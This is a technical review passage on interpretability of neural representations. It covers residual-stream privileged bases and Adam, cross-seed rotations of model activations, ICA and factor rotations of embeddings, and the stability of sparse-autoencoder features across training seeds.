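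Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) confirmed the symmetry on a real model in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*. They trained a transformer with a version of RMSNorm that has a single learned scale, then rotated all its matrices. This changed the model's loss (its average prediction error) by much less than training with a new random seed would have.

### Large values on a few coordinates

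By this argument, no coordinate of the residual stream should be more important than another. A feature would point in an arbitrary direction and be spread over all of them. But Tim Dettmers had found that a few coordinates in large transformers take values up to 20 times larger than any other. Elhage and colleagues saw the same thing in a model with 200 million parameters. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates had an absolute value above 6 at least once, far out in the tails of the distribution.

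They chose kurtosis because it does not depend on a cut-off. Gaussian numbers have a kurtosis of 3. The coordinates of a random direction in a space with many dimensions look like independent Gaussian draws, and so do the coordinates of a sum of such directions. If the model's features point in random directions, the kurtosis should therefore be 3. The trained model's kurtosis was far above 3. After a random rotation it was almost exactly 3, but this checks only the measure, because a random rotation makes the coordinates of any vector with many coordinates look Gaussian.

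Rohe and Zeng's theorem uses the kurtosis of one axis over many people, whereas Elhage and colleagues compute the kurtosis of one vector over its coordinates and then average over many words. The two measures can differ greatly. Suppose a vector has 512 coordinates, of which 511 are Gaussian with variance one and the last is always close to 20. The kurtosis over the coordinates is about 100. But if the last coordinate has a Gaussian distribution around 20 over many words, the kurtosis along every axis is still 3, so varimax would have no high-kurtosis axis to find. A coordinate that is always near 20 also carries very little information about which word the model is reading. High kurtosis in Elhage and colleagues' sense shows that a model treats its coordinates unequally, but not that the coordinates are features.

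To find the cause, they trained several versions of the model.

| Version | Kurtosis in the residual stream | Kurtosis on the axes the layers use |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary layer normalisation | Far above 3 | The same axes |
| Normalisation that treats all directions alike | Far above 3 | The same axes |
| One random rotation between the stream and all the layers | About 3 | Far above 3 |
| A different random rotation at every read and write | About 3 | Slightly above 3 |

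The second row rules out layer normalisation as the cause. The models in the last two rows learned as well as the others, so a transformer doesn't seem to need preferred axes. This counts against rounding, another possible cause. Computers lose precision when they add large and small numbers, so a model might benefit from keeping them in separate coordinates. The third row also shows that the large values follow the axes on which the layers' weights are stored, even when the stream uses different ones. In the last row no two layers share axes, and the effect almost disappears.

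### Adam

This left Adam, the optimiser that adjusts the weights of most language models during training. Ordinary gradient descent moves the weights in proportion to the gradient, which measures how the loss changes with each weight. Adam also divides each weight's step by the typical size of that weight's recent gradients, so its steps depend on the axes.

For example, if the gradient for two weights is steadily 1 and 0.1, gradient descent moves the first weight ten times as far as the second, whereas Adam moves both about equally far. If the axes are turned by 45 degrees, the gradient becomes 0.78 and −0.64, and Adam again moves equally far along each axis. On the original axes, this step changes only the first weight. Gradient descent would take the same step on both sets of axes.

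Elhage and colleagues suspected Adam by elimination but did not test it directly. A later experiment did, using a 12-million-parameter model trained on simple children's stories. Under Adam, the model's kurtosis rose to more than 100 above the Gaussian value. Under gradient descent with momentum, which averages recent gradients but has no preferred axes, the kurtosis stayed at the Gaussian value throughout, though training took about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss. The experiment is strong evidence that Adam causes the large coordinates in this small model. It doesn't show how Adam's steps produce them or whether they have any meaning a person could name.

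### Rotation between seeds

*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) compares nine copies of Pythia-70m, each trained from a different random seed. Pythia-70m is an open language model with about 70 million parameters and 512 coordinates in its residual stream. If Adam aligned every feature with a coordinate, two separately trained models might use the same axes in a different order, but McCann reports something very different.

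The comparison used sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which rebuild activations from a large dictionary of directions. McCann trained an SAE on one copy, applied it to the others, and measured explained variance, which is 1 if the SAE rebuilds the activations perfectly and 0 if it does only as well as always giving the average. From the third layer on, the mean scores were negative.

McCann then ran the same text through two copies and found the rotation that brought their activations closest together. If A₁ and A₂ are tables of the two copies' activations, with one row per word, the rotation R minimises the total squared difference between A₂R and A₁. This is called a Procrustes fit. With a separate rotation for each pair of models and each place in the network, the SAE's score rose to between 0.85 and 0.99.

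The same thing happened within a single training run. An SAE from the end of training scored −0.86 on activations from an early checkpoint, and 0.73 after a rotation. In the blog post *Features of SAEs are universal*, McCann calls this the most doubtful part of the work because it rests on one pair of checkpoints.

McCann concludes that separately trained models learn the same features up to a rotation. The recovered scores are weaker evidence for this than they look. McCann also trained a much smaller transformer to match brackets, and tested its SAE on Gaussian noise with the same mean and covariance as real activations. The SAE reconstructed the noise with scores between 0.94 and 0.98, nearly as high as for real activations. Gaussian noise contains no sparse features, so an SAE of this kind can score well on any data with the right correlations, which a good rotation supplies.

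A more demanding test is whether the same SAE units respond to the same words in both models. On Pythia, the average correlation between a unit's activity in the two models was 0.01 to 0.08, depending on the layer, and rose to 0.25 to 0.44 after the rotation. At best, about half the units had a correlation above 0.5. The models therefore have a good deal in common once a rotation has aligned them, but they differ by more than their coordinates.

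Rotation may help when researchers move steering vectors from one model to another. These vectors are directions added to a model's activations to change its behaviour. On Pythia, three steering vectors taken from one copy of the model disturbed other copies' predictions 1.8 to 10 times as much as that copy's own. McCann recommends rotating the vectors before moving them, but lists the benefit as an untested prediction.

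### Dictionaries that match too well

One of McCann's results is hard to reconcile with the rest. McCann trained a separate SAE on each copy of Pythia and compared their dictionaries. In the middle layers, the directions in one dictionary had an average cosine of 0.91 to 0.93 with their best matches in the other (a cosine of 1 means the same direction). Other researchers have taken similar numbers as evidence that models learn the same features.

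Random rotations should make such matches practically impossible. In 512 dimensions, two random directions typically have an absolute cosine of about 0.04. McCann's Pythia dictionaries had eight entries per dimension, or 4,096 in all, and the best match for a random direction among that many has a cosine of about 0.16. If the second model's features are the first model's features after a rotation, its dictionary should be rotated too, because it has to reconstruct activations in the second model's coordinates. This conflicts with McCann's suggestion that the dictionaries match and only the encoder, the part of the SAE that takes the activations as input, depends on the rotation.

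A shared starting point could explain the match. An SAE's dictionary begins as random directions, which training then adjusts. If McCann's program started every SAE from the same random numbers and training changed the directions only a little, the dictionaries would match regardless of what the models had learned. McCann does not say whether the SAEs shared a starting point. SAEs with different starting points agree much less, even when trained on the same model. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found only 30 per cent of features in common in one case.

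If this is what happened, and the two dictionaries moved away from the start in unrelated ways, a cosine of 0.92 between them would mean that each direction still has a cosine of about 0.96 with its random starting point, a turn of only 16 degrees. Such a dictionary would contain little information about the model's features. It could still reconstruct activations well, because 4,096 random directions are far more than enough to cover 512 dimensions. That would be consistent with the smaller model's high scores on Gaussian noise.

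Anyone with the trained SAEs could check this in minutes. If each entry in one dictionary matches the entry with the same number in the other, the match comes from the SAEs' shared initial values. Retraining the SAEs from different random initial values would be a fuller test. McCann's rotations do not depend on the answer, because they are fitted to the activations, not the dictionaries.

### Random rotations and Adam's preferred axes

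McCann goes further and argues that the fitted rotations are completely random, as if drawn uniformly from all possible rotations. This seems to conflict with the evidence about Adam, since Pythia was also trained with Adam. Adam doesn't determine which feature ends up on which coordinate, so one would expect the rotations only to reorder the coordinates, perhaps with some signs reversed.

Two of McCann's tests cannot distinguish a random rotation from a random reordering. The first measures the distance between the fitted rotation and the identity matrix, calculated as the square root of the sum of squared differences between their entries. The second measures how evenly the rotation's eigenvalues are spread around the unit circle. Only the third test, which measures the distance from the fitted rotation to the nearest reordering, can distinguish the two.

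| | McCann's fitted rotations | A random rotation | A random reordering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the identity | 31.99 | 32.00 | 31.97 |
| Eigenvalues around the circle | Nearly even | Nearly even | Nearly even |
| Distance from the nearest reordering | 29.6 | About 29.9 | 0 |

The third row shows that the models differ in more than the order of their coordinates. McCann treats 29.6 as exactly the value expected by chance. A rough calculation for random rotations gives 29.9, or 29.8 if the reordering may also reverse signs. The fitted rotations are therefore slightly closer to a reordering than random rotations would be. The difference is about what we would see if five to ten of the 512 coordinates had exact partners in the other model. A simulation would show whether it is real.

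The fitting method may also make the rotations look more random than they are. It fits a rotation to all 512 dimensions, including those in which the activations hardly vary, and in those dimensions it mostly fits noise. According to McCann, the activations before the first layer vary in very few directions, yet the rotations fitted there pass the eigenvalue test as easily as the others.

A more sensitive comparison shows some agreement between models' coordinates. De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, gave the same 627 sentences to pairs of models. They matched each coordinate in one model to the most strongly correlated coordinate in the other, whatever its position, and then measured the correlation on sentences they had held back. They repeated the procedure after randomly rotating one model's axes. Between Pythia-160M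 and twelve other models, the average correlation was 0.27 on the models' own axes and 0.25 after rotation. The drop was small but occurred in all twelve pairs.

De Varda and colleagues also followed pairs of Pythia models, at five sizes, that differed only in their seed. Before training, the models' own axes had an average advantage of 0.003 over rotated ones, which could have been chance. By the end of training, the advantage was 0.014. So the axes of separately trained models agree slightly, mostly because of training.

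Both sets of findings can therefore be true. The orientation of most of the residual stream varies almost freely from one seed to the next, while training slightly favours the coordinate axes, an effect that McCann's tests were too coarse to detect. De Varda and colleagues suggest how Adam could produce this preference. The neurons inside a transformer's layers have preferred axes because of their activation function. If a coordinate of the stream gets most of its input from a few of these neurons, it may take on some of their behaviour, and Adam adjusts each of those connections separately.

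However, the coordinates are far from the best axes for reading off language features. De Varda and colleagues fitted a single rotation to 16 tasks covering grammar, word endings and ratings of words, and its axes matched the labels much better than the coordinates did. But the tasks have only 23 labels and ratings in total, while each model has at least 768 coordinates, so a rotation can easily align a separate axis with almost every label. The labels determine those axes, much as a researcher's choice of ratings determined the axes for mood.

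### Shared axes in brains and image networks

Neuroscientists also disagree about whether single neurons matter or only the pattern across a whole population. Networks trained from different starting weights may converge on similar neurons, or they may learn similar spaces with arbitrarily rotated axes (*Soft Matching Distance*, 2023). Many standard methods for comparing brains with networks cannot distinguish these possibilities because they use only the distances between activations, which rotation does not change.

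Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*, used methods whose results depend on the choice of axes. They found consistent axes between people, between networks with different designs and training goals, and between brain areas and networks that handle the same sense. Networks develop some of the same axes as the human brain even though faces and food don't matter to them. This weakens the explanation that parts of the brain respond to faces or food because these things matter to people.

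The evidence that networks have axes of their own seems weaker for language models. De Varda and colleagues compared language models with brain scans of people reading sentences. Randomly rotating the models' axes lowered the average correlation between a spot in the brain and its best-matching coordinate from 0.065 to 0.054 in one experiment and from 0.071 to 0.052 in another. They report that the existing axes are much closer to the best possible rotation in image networks and the sensory parts of the brain than in language models.

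The activation function is a likely reason for the difference, since it acts directly on the neurons of an image network but not on the residual stream. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) adds that a hard task has few good solutions, so separately trained networks would tend to develop the same neurons. De Varda and colleagues point out that this account does not predict preferred axes in the residual stream, because no activation function acts on its individual coordinates.

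Srivastava, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks*, asked whether preferred axes help a network do its job. They trained 180 image classifiers, some to match the axes of a reference network as closely as possible and others to avoid them. The networks trained to match were more accurate at every layer tested, and the gap was wider for deeper layers. They take this as evidence that the right axes improve performance when a network has activation functions. But their measure of alignment also depends on the overall arrangement of the activations, so the networks trained to avoid the reference may have lost useful information as well as useful axes. Comparing networks that could differ from the reference only by a rotation would separate the two explanations.

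## Rotating word vectors and language-model activations

De Varda and colleagues found only slight reason to treat the coordinates of a language model's residual stream as its natural axes. Several researchers have therefore rotated the axes, as psychologists do in factor analysis, until each one is easy to name. Success could mean that the new axes are more readable, so that a person can label them; stable, so that someone who repeats the fit gets the same axes; or used by the network, so that a change along one axis alters the model's output in a way the label would predict. Readability is by far the easiest to test, and it has had most of the attention.

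### Thurstone's method applied to words

A word vector is a list of a few hundred numbers that a small network learns from the contexts in which a word appears. Words with similar uses get similar vectors, but a single coordinate seldom means anything. Park, Bak and Oh (2017), in *Rotated Word Vector Representations and their Interpretability*, treated a table of such vectors as a table of loadings, with words in place of tests. They trained two common kinds, skip-gram and GloVe, on 1.7 billion words of Wikipedia. Each table had 306,491 rows and 300 columns. They rotated both tables with four members of the Crawford–Ferguson family: quartimax, varimax, parsimax and factor parsimony. Parsimax gives more weight to the columns than varimax does, and factor parsimony considers only the columns.

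Their measure of readability comes from a game called word intrusion. Take the five words with the highest values on an axis, such as "daughter", "wife", "sister", "mother" and "son", and add an intruder that scores low on this axis but high on another, such as "bigram". If people can spot the intruder, the five words have something in common. Human judges would have needed to play thousands of rounds, so Park and colleagues calculated a distance ratio instead:

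average distance from the intruder to the five words / average distance among the five words

The distance between two words is based on the cosine between their vectors. A ratio of 1 means the intruder fits in as well as the others do.

| Vectors | Skip-gram | GloVe |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.26 | 1.10 |
| Sparse overcomplete | 1.09 | 1.05 |
| Quartimax, right angles | 1.48 | 1.25 |
| Varimax, right angles | 1.48 | 1.29 |
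| Parsimax, right angles | 1.60 | 1.26 |
| Factor parsimony, right angles | 1.30 | 1.10 |
| Varimax, oblique | 1.40 | 1.22 |

The sparse overcomplete vectors describe each word by 3,000 numbers, most of them zero. They scored below the original vectors, so sparsity alone did not produce coherent axes by this measure. The gain from rotation is easy to see in the top words on individual axes. On one randomly chosen skip-gram axis, they were "mining", "footballer", "population", "laps" and "settled". On an axis from the parsimax rotation, they were "twitter", "facebook", "youtube", "myspace" and "internet".

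However, no person judged the axes, and the distances come from the same vectors that the researchers rotated. A high ratio shows that an axis points at a tight cluster of words. People could probably name most such clusters, but the ratio does not measure whether they can. Some rows are also harder to compare because oblique rotation and sparse recoding change the distances, whereas orthogonal rotation preserves them.

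A proof from the same year seems at first to rule out any gain. Zobnin (2017), in *Rotations and Interpretability of Word Embeddings*, scored an axis by taking every pair of words, multiplying their two values on the axis by the similarity of their vectors, and adding up the results. If W is the table of word vectors and Q a rotation, the total over all the axes is

tr(Q′W′WW′WQ) = tr(W′WW′W)

where tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. Q has dropped out, so every rotation is equally readable on average. The measure depends only on W′W, which carries the same information as a table of correlations, and a rotation can only move the total from one axis to another. The distance ratio escapes this result because it ignores all but five words per axis. Rotation therefore improves the extremes of each axis, which are what people look at when they choose a label.

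Park and colleagues also found that usually only one end of an axis is coherent. With parsimax, the ratios for the two ends were correlated at −0.73, and scoring only the stronger end raised the average from 1.60 to 2.44. Some axes paired words that follow one another in sentences, with "depends" and "rely" at one end and "on" and "upon" at the other.

Rotation left the vectors about as useful as before. A rotation that keeps the axes at right angles can't change cosines, so scores on word similarity and analogies stayed the same, and accuracy on four classification tasks changed by at most one percentage point. Oblique varimax raised the correlation with human similarity ratings from 0.37 to 0.42 but lowered accuracy on grammatical analogies from 65 to 62 per cent. These tests show that the information survives rotation, but not whether a model uses it, because the researchers trained separate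 classifiers on the finished vectors.

### Fitting the axes again

Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira (2023), in *Discovering Universal Geometry in Embeddings with ICA*, rotated word vectors with independent component analysis (ICA) instead. On a smaller set of skip-gram vectors, the distance ratio was 1.57 for ICA, 1.26 for varimax and 1.13 for PCA. "Ferrari" scored high on one ICA axis for cars and another for Italian things. They also fitted ICA separately to seven languages and found matching axes that they described as nearly universal, including ones for first names, ships and plants.

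Their own translation test suggests a more modest conclusion, that the languages share some axes but far from all of them. When they used the matched axes to translate English words into five other languages, the first guess was right 19 per cent of the time, compared with 1 per cent for PCA and 85 per cent for a mapping learned from known translations.

Even when components agree across languages, they still need to be tested by refitting the same data. Zobnin trained two models on the Russian Wikipedia and compared their principal components. The leading components shared many extreme words, but the later ones, which explain nearly equal amounts of variance, did not match reliably. Li, Matsuda and Yanaka (2024) tested ICA directly in *Exploring Intra and Inter-language Consistency in Embeddings with ICA*. They ran it ten times on the vectors for each of three languages and sorted the 3,000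 components into 300 clusters. A cluster's quality index is close to 1 if its components are similar to one another and unlike those outside it. The index exceeded 0.8 for 118 clusters in English, 104 in Chinese and 64 in Japanese.

By that standard, well over half of the axes from a single run are not dependable, even in English. A researcher who fits ICA once and labels the axes cannot tell which of them would reappear in another run. *Structure Retention in Embedding Spaces as a Predictor of Benchmark Performance* (2026) reports a more encouraging result for one prominent component in newer text-embedding models, which usually reappeared across eight runs from different starting points. In one of the worse cases, six runs converged on one version of the component and the other two converged on another. This looks like the local optima that Browne found with Thurstone's boxes.

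### How ICA Lens works

Word vectors are fixed, whereas a language model's activations depend on the whole preceding text. In *ICA Lens*, Liu and Han (2026) applied ICA to the residual streams of the language models GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B Base. They wanted to get a first look at a model, using little computation, before anyone trains sparse autoencoders on it. They say that one public collection of autoencoders for Gemma 2 took more than a fifth of the computation used to train GPT-3.

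For each layer, the procedure is:

1. Run the model on ordinary documents and record its activations at one million positions.
2. Divide each activation by its length, so that a few enormous ones don't dominate the fit.
3. Subtract the average and whiten the result.
4. Search for the rotation that makes the components as non-Gaussian as possible.

Rohe and Zeng's theorem showed that the data can determine such a rotation. Liu and Han use the average of log cosh(s), where s is a component's score, to measure how far the component is from Gaussian. For variables with variance one, this average is 0.37 if the variable is Gaussian, 0.25 if it is zero 90 per cent of the time, and 0.43 if it is always plus or minus one. Maximising the total, as their formula specifies, would favour light tails, but their algorithm, FastICA, can find departures from Gaussian in either direction. For large scores,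 log cosh grows in proportion to the score, while the varimax criterion grows with its fourth power, so a few extreme activations have less influence than under varimax.

FastICA adjusts all the axes in rounds and normally stops when they no longer change. On language-model activations, the axes often never stopped changing. With this standard stopping rule and unnormalised activations, only two of GPT-2's twelve layers gave an acceptable result.

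| Layers accepted, out of 12 | All components must settle | 95% of components must settle |
|---|---|---|
| Original activations | 2 | 6 |
| Activations divided by their length | 8 | 10 |

For layers that still failed, Liu and Han halved the number of components and tried again. They did not explain why some components keep moving. One possibility is that several directions in a layer are nearly Gaussian, in which case no position of the axes among them is better than another.

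They label a component "stable" once it has settled, which means only that it stopped moving within one run. They don't report refitting from different random starts, as Li and colleagues did. Settling alone is a weak test. Nine layers passed the strictest rule with only 1,000 activations, compared with eight with the full million. GPT-2's activations have 768 dimensions, so 1,000 points can easily show accidental patterns, and a rotation that settles on them may describe the sample rather than the model.

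### Uncorrelated components

Whitening removes all correlation between the components, and no later rotation can restore it. The method therefore assumes that the components are uncorrelated, an assumption Thurstone eventually gave up for mental abilities.

The six mental tests show how much the assumption can distort the result. When an axis is drawn through each cluster of tests, verbal and numerical ability correlate at 0.86. ICA cannot return these axes because its components are uncorrelated. In the closest uncorrelated pair, each axis would correlate at 0.87 with the ability it was supposed to represent and at 0.49 with the other one. For two features with a correlation of 0.5, the distortion is smaller, and these correlations would be 0.97 and 0.26. Topics in text tend to occur together, as courts and legal citations probably do, so a component labelled "court" may have some of the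 citation feature subtracted from it.

Park and colleagues kept the axes at right angles but did not whiten their word vectors, so the rotated coordinates could still be correlated. They also tried oblique rotations, which do not require the axes to be at right angles. These gave lower distance ratios but better similarity scores, so it remains unclear which kind of rotation suits language better.

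### Kurtosis and labels

Liu and Han projected the activations onto random directions, onto the directions in public sparse autoencoders, and onto their ICA axes, and computed the kurtosis of each projection. In all three models, the projections onto random directions were close to Gaussian, those onto the autoencoders' directions were clearly heavier-tailed, and those onto the ICA axes were heavier-tailed still. ICA selects axes for high kurtosis, so the last result only confirms that the search worked. The autoencoder result is more interesting, because nobody trained those directions to have high kurtosis.

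However, a direction can have high kurtosis without being meaningful. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026) describes a method that rotates a single neuron's weights towards directions with high kurtosis over the model's vocabulary. The method needs a penalty for moving too far from the original weights, because otherwise the search could end at an arbitrary high-kurtosis direction.

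To test whether people could interpret the axes, Liu and Han randomly selected 50 settled components from each model. Annotators studied the text on which each component was strongest, proposed a label, and wrote new sentences to test it. They labelled 142 of the 150 components, 127 of them with high confidence. A second expert then wrote new test sentences for those 127 and judged 121 labels supported and six partly supported.

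The tests could have contradicted the labels, so they are much stronger evidence than a list of top words. For example, a GPT-2 component labelled "gaming language" scored 16.4 on the word "by" in a sentence about healers overwhelmed by damage when a tank fails to kite, and −0.3 on the same word in a parallel sentence about a manager who does not delegate. But the annotators did not label autoencoder features, principal components or random directions by the same procedure, so the audit shows that ICA axes are readable but not that they are more readable than the alternatives. The second expert also saw the first label before testing it.

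About two thirds of the sampled components responded to particular words, letters or short phrases. One in GPT-2's first layer responded to "after" and had a kurtosis of about 300, which is what a component would have if it were zero on all but one word in 300. Components with higher kurtosis seem easier to interpret. Of the eight components that the annotators could not interpret, six had a kurtosis within 1.2 of the Gaussian value. Liu and Han also measured how many words of preceding text a component needs before it responds. This number correlated with kurtosis at between −0.41 and −0.50, so the most non-Gaussian components tend to need the least context.

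A search for non-Gaussian axes may therefore favour patterns that are easy to label because they are local. Some of these patterns may depend little on what the model has learned. Every word has its own input vector, so ICA would probably find an axis for some common words even before training. Repeating the audit on an untrained network would show how many of the 127 labels depend on training.

The ICA axes overlap only partly with those of the autoencoders. For a typical component in the audit, the closest autoencoder direction had a cosine of 0.42 to 0.44, depending on the model. In GPT-2, the figure for a random direction would be about 0.15. The component for "after" was one of these moderate matches, but its closest autoencoder feature was also the most active one on that word.

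### Scores on SAEBench

SAEBench is a standard set of tests for sparse autoencoders. One of them, sparse probing, picks the few features that best separate two kinds of text, such as world news and other news, and trains a simple classifier on only those features. On this test, ICA did about as well as the public autoencoders and consistently better than PCA. PCA and ICA start from the same whitened data and differ only by a rotation, so when both keep the same number of components, the gap between them is due to the choice of axes. This is probably the study's best evidence that ICA's axes are a better choice than axes chosen by variance.

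The other test, targeted probe perturbation, trains a classifier for each topic, sets the features most associated with one topic to zero, and checks whether this degrades that topic's classifier more than the others. ICA scored higher than the autoencoders when the test removed a small or moderate number of features, but the autoencoders caught up as the number grew.

That second result deserves little weight. Chanin's *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) checked the tests on artificial activations whose true features were known. At the usual setting of ten removed features, an autoencoder's perturbation score had a correlation of −0.03 with how well it recovered the true features. With 500 features removed, the score on a real language model fell during training, so an untrained autoencoder would look better than a trained one. Chanin advises against using the test at all.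 Liu and Han cite the audit and say they treat the test as one diagnostic among several, but they still report the result in their abstract.

Sparse probing was much more reliable, with correlations of roughly 0.5 to 0.9 on features the autoencoders could have learned. But on its easiest artificial tasks, nearly all the trained autoencoders scored above 0.99, even though their recovery of the true features ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. ICA and the autoencoders could therefore tie on sparse probing and still differ in quality.

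### Whether the model uses the axes

Even a reliable perturbation test would not settle this. The test measures how removing features from an activation affects outside classifiers, but the question is how it affects the model's own predictions. A direction can carry information that a classifier detects but the rest of the network does not use.

| Study | Readable | Stable under refitting | Used by the network |
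|---|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues | Tested by distance ratio | Not tested | Not tested |
| Zobnin | Tested by a similarity formula | Tested for principal components | Not tested |
| Yamagiwa and colleagues | Tested by distance ratio | Compared only across languages and models | Not tested |
| Li and colleagues | Judged by people, for matches between languages | Tested with ten fits | Not tested |
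| Liu and Han | Tested by experts and by probing | Checked only within one fit | Tested only through outside classifiers |

Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, looked for the part of Llama 2-7b's residual stream that represents when a song, film or book came out, and found a curve that bends through several dimensions. After a varimax rotation of the five best-predicted features, the axes roughly separated the decades from the 1950s to the 2010s. A similar rotation of 32 features for places in the United States gave axes that corresponded to many of the states. Modell then took vectors that trace the time curve and added them to the model's activations, which could push its answers about release dates towards a chosen year.

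The model evidently uses the curve, but rotating the axes changes neither the curve nor the vectors that move the model along it. The experiment would have come out the same without varimax, so it gives no reason to think that the model computes with decades. *From Directions to Regions* (2026), which fits factor models to activations, acknowledges the same limitation.

To test the ICA axes, one would have to compare them with other axes in the same subspace. One could remove each of two ICA components in turn while the model runs, record how its next-word predictions change, and then repeat this with the two directions halfway between them. If the model computes with the ICA axes, removing one should change only the predictions that fit its label, while removing a halfway direction should change predictions that fit either label.

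## Sparse autoencoders: more features than dimensions

ICA Lens could find at most 768 components in a layer of GPT-2, one for each dimension. Many researchers suspect that language models represent far more properties than that. If each input has only a few of these properties, a network can represent each property with its own direction even when there are more properties than dimensions, because overlapping directions are seldom active together. Elhage and colleagues call this superposition.

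An analyst who uses a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to look for these larger sets has to decide how many directions to include as well as where they point. The number largely determines how fine-grained the directions are.

### Reconstruction and sparsity

An SAE computes a strength for each of its units, then adds up the units' directions in proportion to their strengths:

z = σ(Wx + b)

x̂ = Dz + c

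Here x is the activation, z lists the strengths, and x̂ is the reconstruction. The columns of D are the directions, which together make up the dictionary. The function σ, often ReLU, sets many strengths to zero and leaves none negative. Training adjusts W, D, b and c to minimise the average of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σⱼ |zⱼ|

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the L1 penalty, the sum of the strengths multiplied by a constant λ that the analyst chooses. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) explains that the directions must have length one. Otherwise the SAE could double the length of every direction and halve every strength, which would halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction.

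The penalty also pulls the strengths of the active units below the values that would give the best reconstruction. TopK SAEs avoid this by dropping the penalty. They keep the k largest strengths for each activation and set the rest to zero.

Either rule acts as a rotation criterion. With the reconstruction error alone, one could remix the units as freely as factors without changing the fit, as Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position*. The L1 penalty, which sums the absolute activations, favours some of these mixtures over others. For an activation of (1, 1), the penalty is 2 on the original axes but only 1.41 on axes turned by 45 degrees, where only one value is nonzero. L1 rotation minimises the same sum for a table of loadings, while SAEs apply it to the scores.

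### One activation, several codes

Suppose a two-dimensional activation represents how blue and how square an object is, and the dictionary has three directions: (1, 0) for "blue", (0, 1) for "square" and (0.71, 0.71) for "blue square". The first two directions are enough to represent any such activation, so with the third, the same activation can have several codes.

| Activation | Code | Active units | Sum of strengths |
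|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | Blue 1, square 1 | 2 | 2 |
| (1, 1) | Blue square 1.41 | 1 | 1.41 |
| (2, 1) | Blue 2, square 1 | 2 | 3 |
| (2, 1) | Blue 1, blue square 1.41 | 2 | 2.41 |

All four codes reconstruct their activations perfectly. For (2, 1), a rule that allows two active units does not favour either of the last two codes. The L1 penalty favours the code with "blue square" for both activations. Leask and colleagues describe a larger version with three colours and three shapes. Six units could represent every object with two active at a time, but nine units, one for each combination, need only one active. Sparsity therefore favours learning the combinations in an SAE with room for nine units, even if colour and shape are quite separate in the network.

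Whether a sparse code is guaranteed to be unique depends on the dictionary's spark, the smallest number of its directions that are linearly dependent. If the spark is greater than 2k, no activation can have two exact codes with k or fewer active units, because their difference would give a dependent set of at most 2k directions. In the example the spark is 3, so only codes with a single active unit are guaranteed to be unique. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) cites a stronger result, that a TopK SAE with exact sparsity and no reconstruction error would have unique features, apart from their order and scale.

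Real SAEs typically leave 10 to 20 per cent of the variance unexplained, and many different codes may fit within that margin. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) proves that for some dictionaries a second encoder can always match the first one's accuracy while activating different units on some inputs. However, it also proves that two SAEs must have nearly the same directions and strengths, up to order and sign, if the errors are small, the units that occur together point in sufficiently different directions, and the combinations of units are varied enough.

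Their measurements suggest that ordinary SAEs fall short of this. They trained TopK SAEs with 4,096 units on Pythia-160M, from different random seeds. After matching, the directions in two dictionaries had an average cosine of 0.81. But of the units that were active in at least one of the two SAEs for a given input, only about 40 per cent were active in both. Allowing negative strengths raised the overlap to 63 per cent but made the reconstruction slightly worse. The mismatch in active units resembles a problem psychologists met with factor scores, which the loadings do not determine.

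### Different seeds, different features

Paulo and Belrose found the 30 per cent overlap between SAEs with 131,000 units, trained on one layer of Meta's Llama 3 8B. The SAEs were trained on the same data in the same order and differed only in their random starting weights. To compare two SAEs, they paired each unit in one with a unit in the other to maximise the total cosine similarity. They did this once for the encoders and once for the decoders, and counted a feature as shared only if both pairings matched the same two units and both cosines were at least 0.7. Two SAEs with 32,768 units, trained on the smaller Pythia-160M, shared 42 per cent of their features. Even with nine such SAEs, about 35 per cent of the units in one had no counterpart in any of the others.

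Some of the unpaired units were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label predicted its activity with 87 per cent accuracy. The other SAE had no similar unit. So a researcher who finds no unit for a property can't conclude that the model doesn't represent it.

The overlap fell as the dictionaries grew and as more units were active at once, and rose with longer training. SAEs with an L1 penalty agreed more than TopK SAEs of the same sparsity. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) examined this in more detail on GPT-2 in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 copies of their main TopK SAE and, for each unit, counted the other runs that contained a direction with a cosine of at least 0.7 to that unit's direction.

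| Type of SAE | Active units | Explained variance | Units found in at least 95% of other runs | Units found in at most 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty | 62 | 0.83 | 81% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU (a learned threshold for each unit) | 58 | 0.88 | 62% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.89 | 52% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.86 | 62% | 5.3% |

These SAEs look more stable than Paulo and Belrose's, but they are smaller, with 16,384 units, and were matched by a looser rule. The gap between L1 and TopK remains even when TopK uses half as many units. Paulo and Belrose suggest that TopK is harder to optimise because its output jumps when one unit replaces another among the largest k. The blue-square example suggests another possible reason, since two codes were equally good under TopK, while the same one was always better under L1.

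Sparse autoencoders trained with an L1 penalty can agree closely across seeds and still learn the wrong features. If the penalty favours a single "blue square" feature over separate "blue" and "square" features, it will do so for every seed.

Agreement can also come from the starting weights, as it may have for McCann's dictionaries. Paulo and Belrose learned that every SAE in Google DeepMind's public Gemma Scope collection started from the same seed, which probably explains why another team found it easy to match features between layers. *Aligned Training* (2026) proposes a change in training that makes both L1 and TopK SAEs more consistent. It also reports that an earlier method appeared stable because its SAEs shared starting weights.

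### Rotation within a shared subspace

When a feature does not reappear in a new SAE, the new SAE may have missed that part of the activation space or covered it with different directions. Gerasimov and colleagues found evidence for the second explanation. The unstable units in one run had an effective dimension of about 60 to 65 per cent of the full 768, compared with 80 per cent for the stable units. The leading directions of the unstable units' subspace accounted for the unstable units in other runs nearly as well as for those in the same run.

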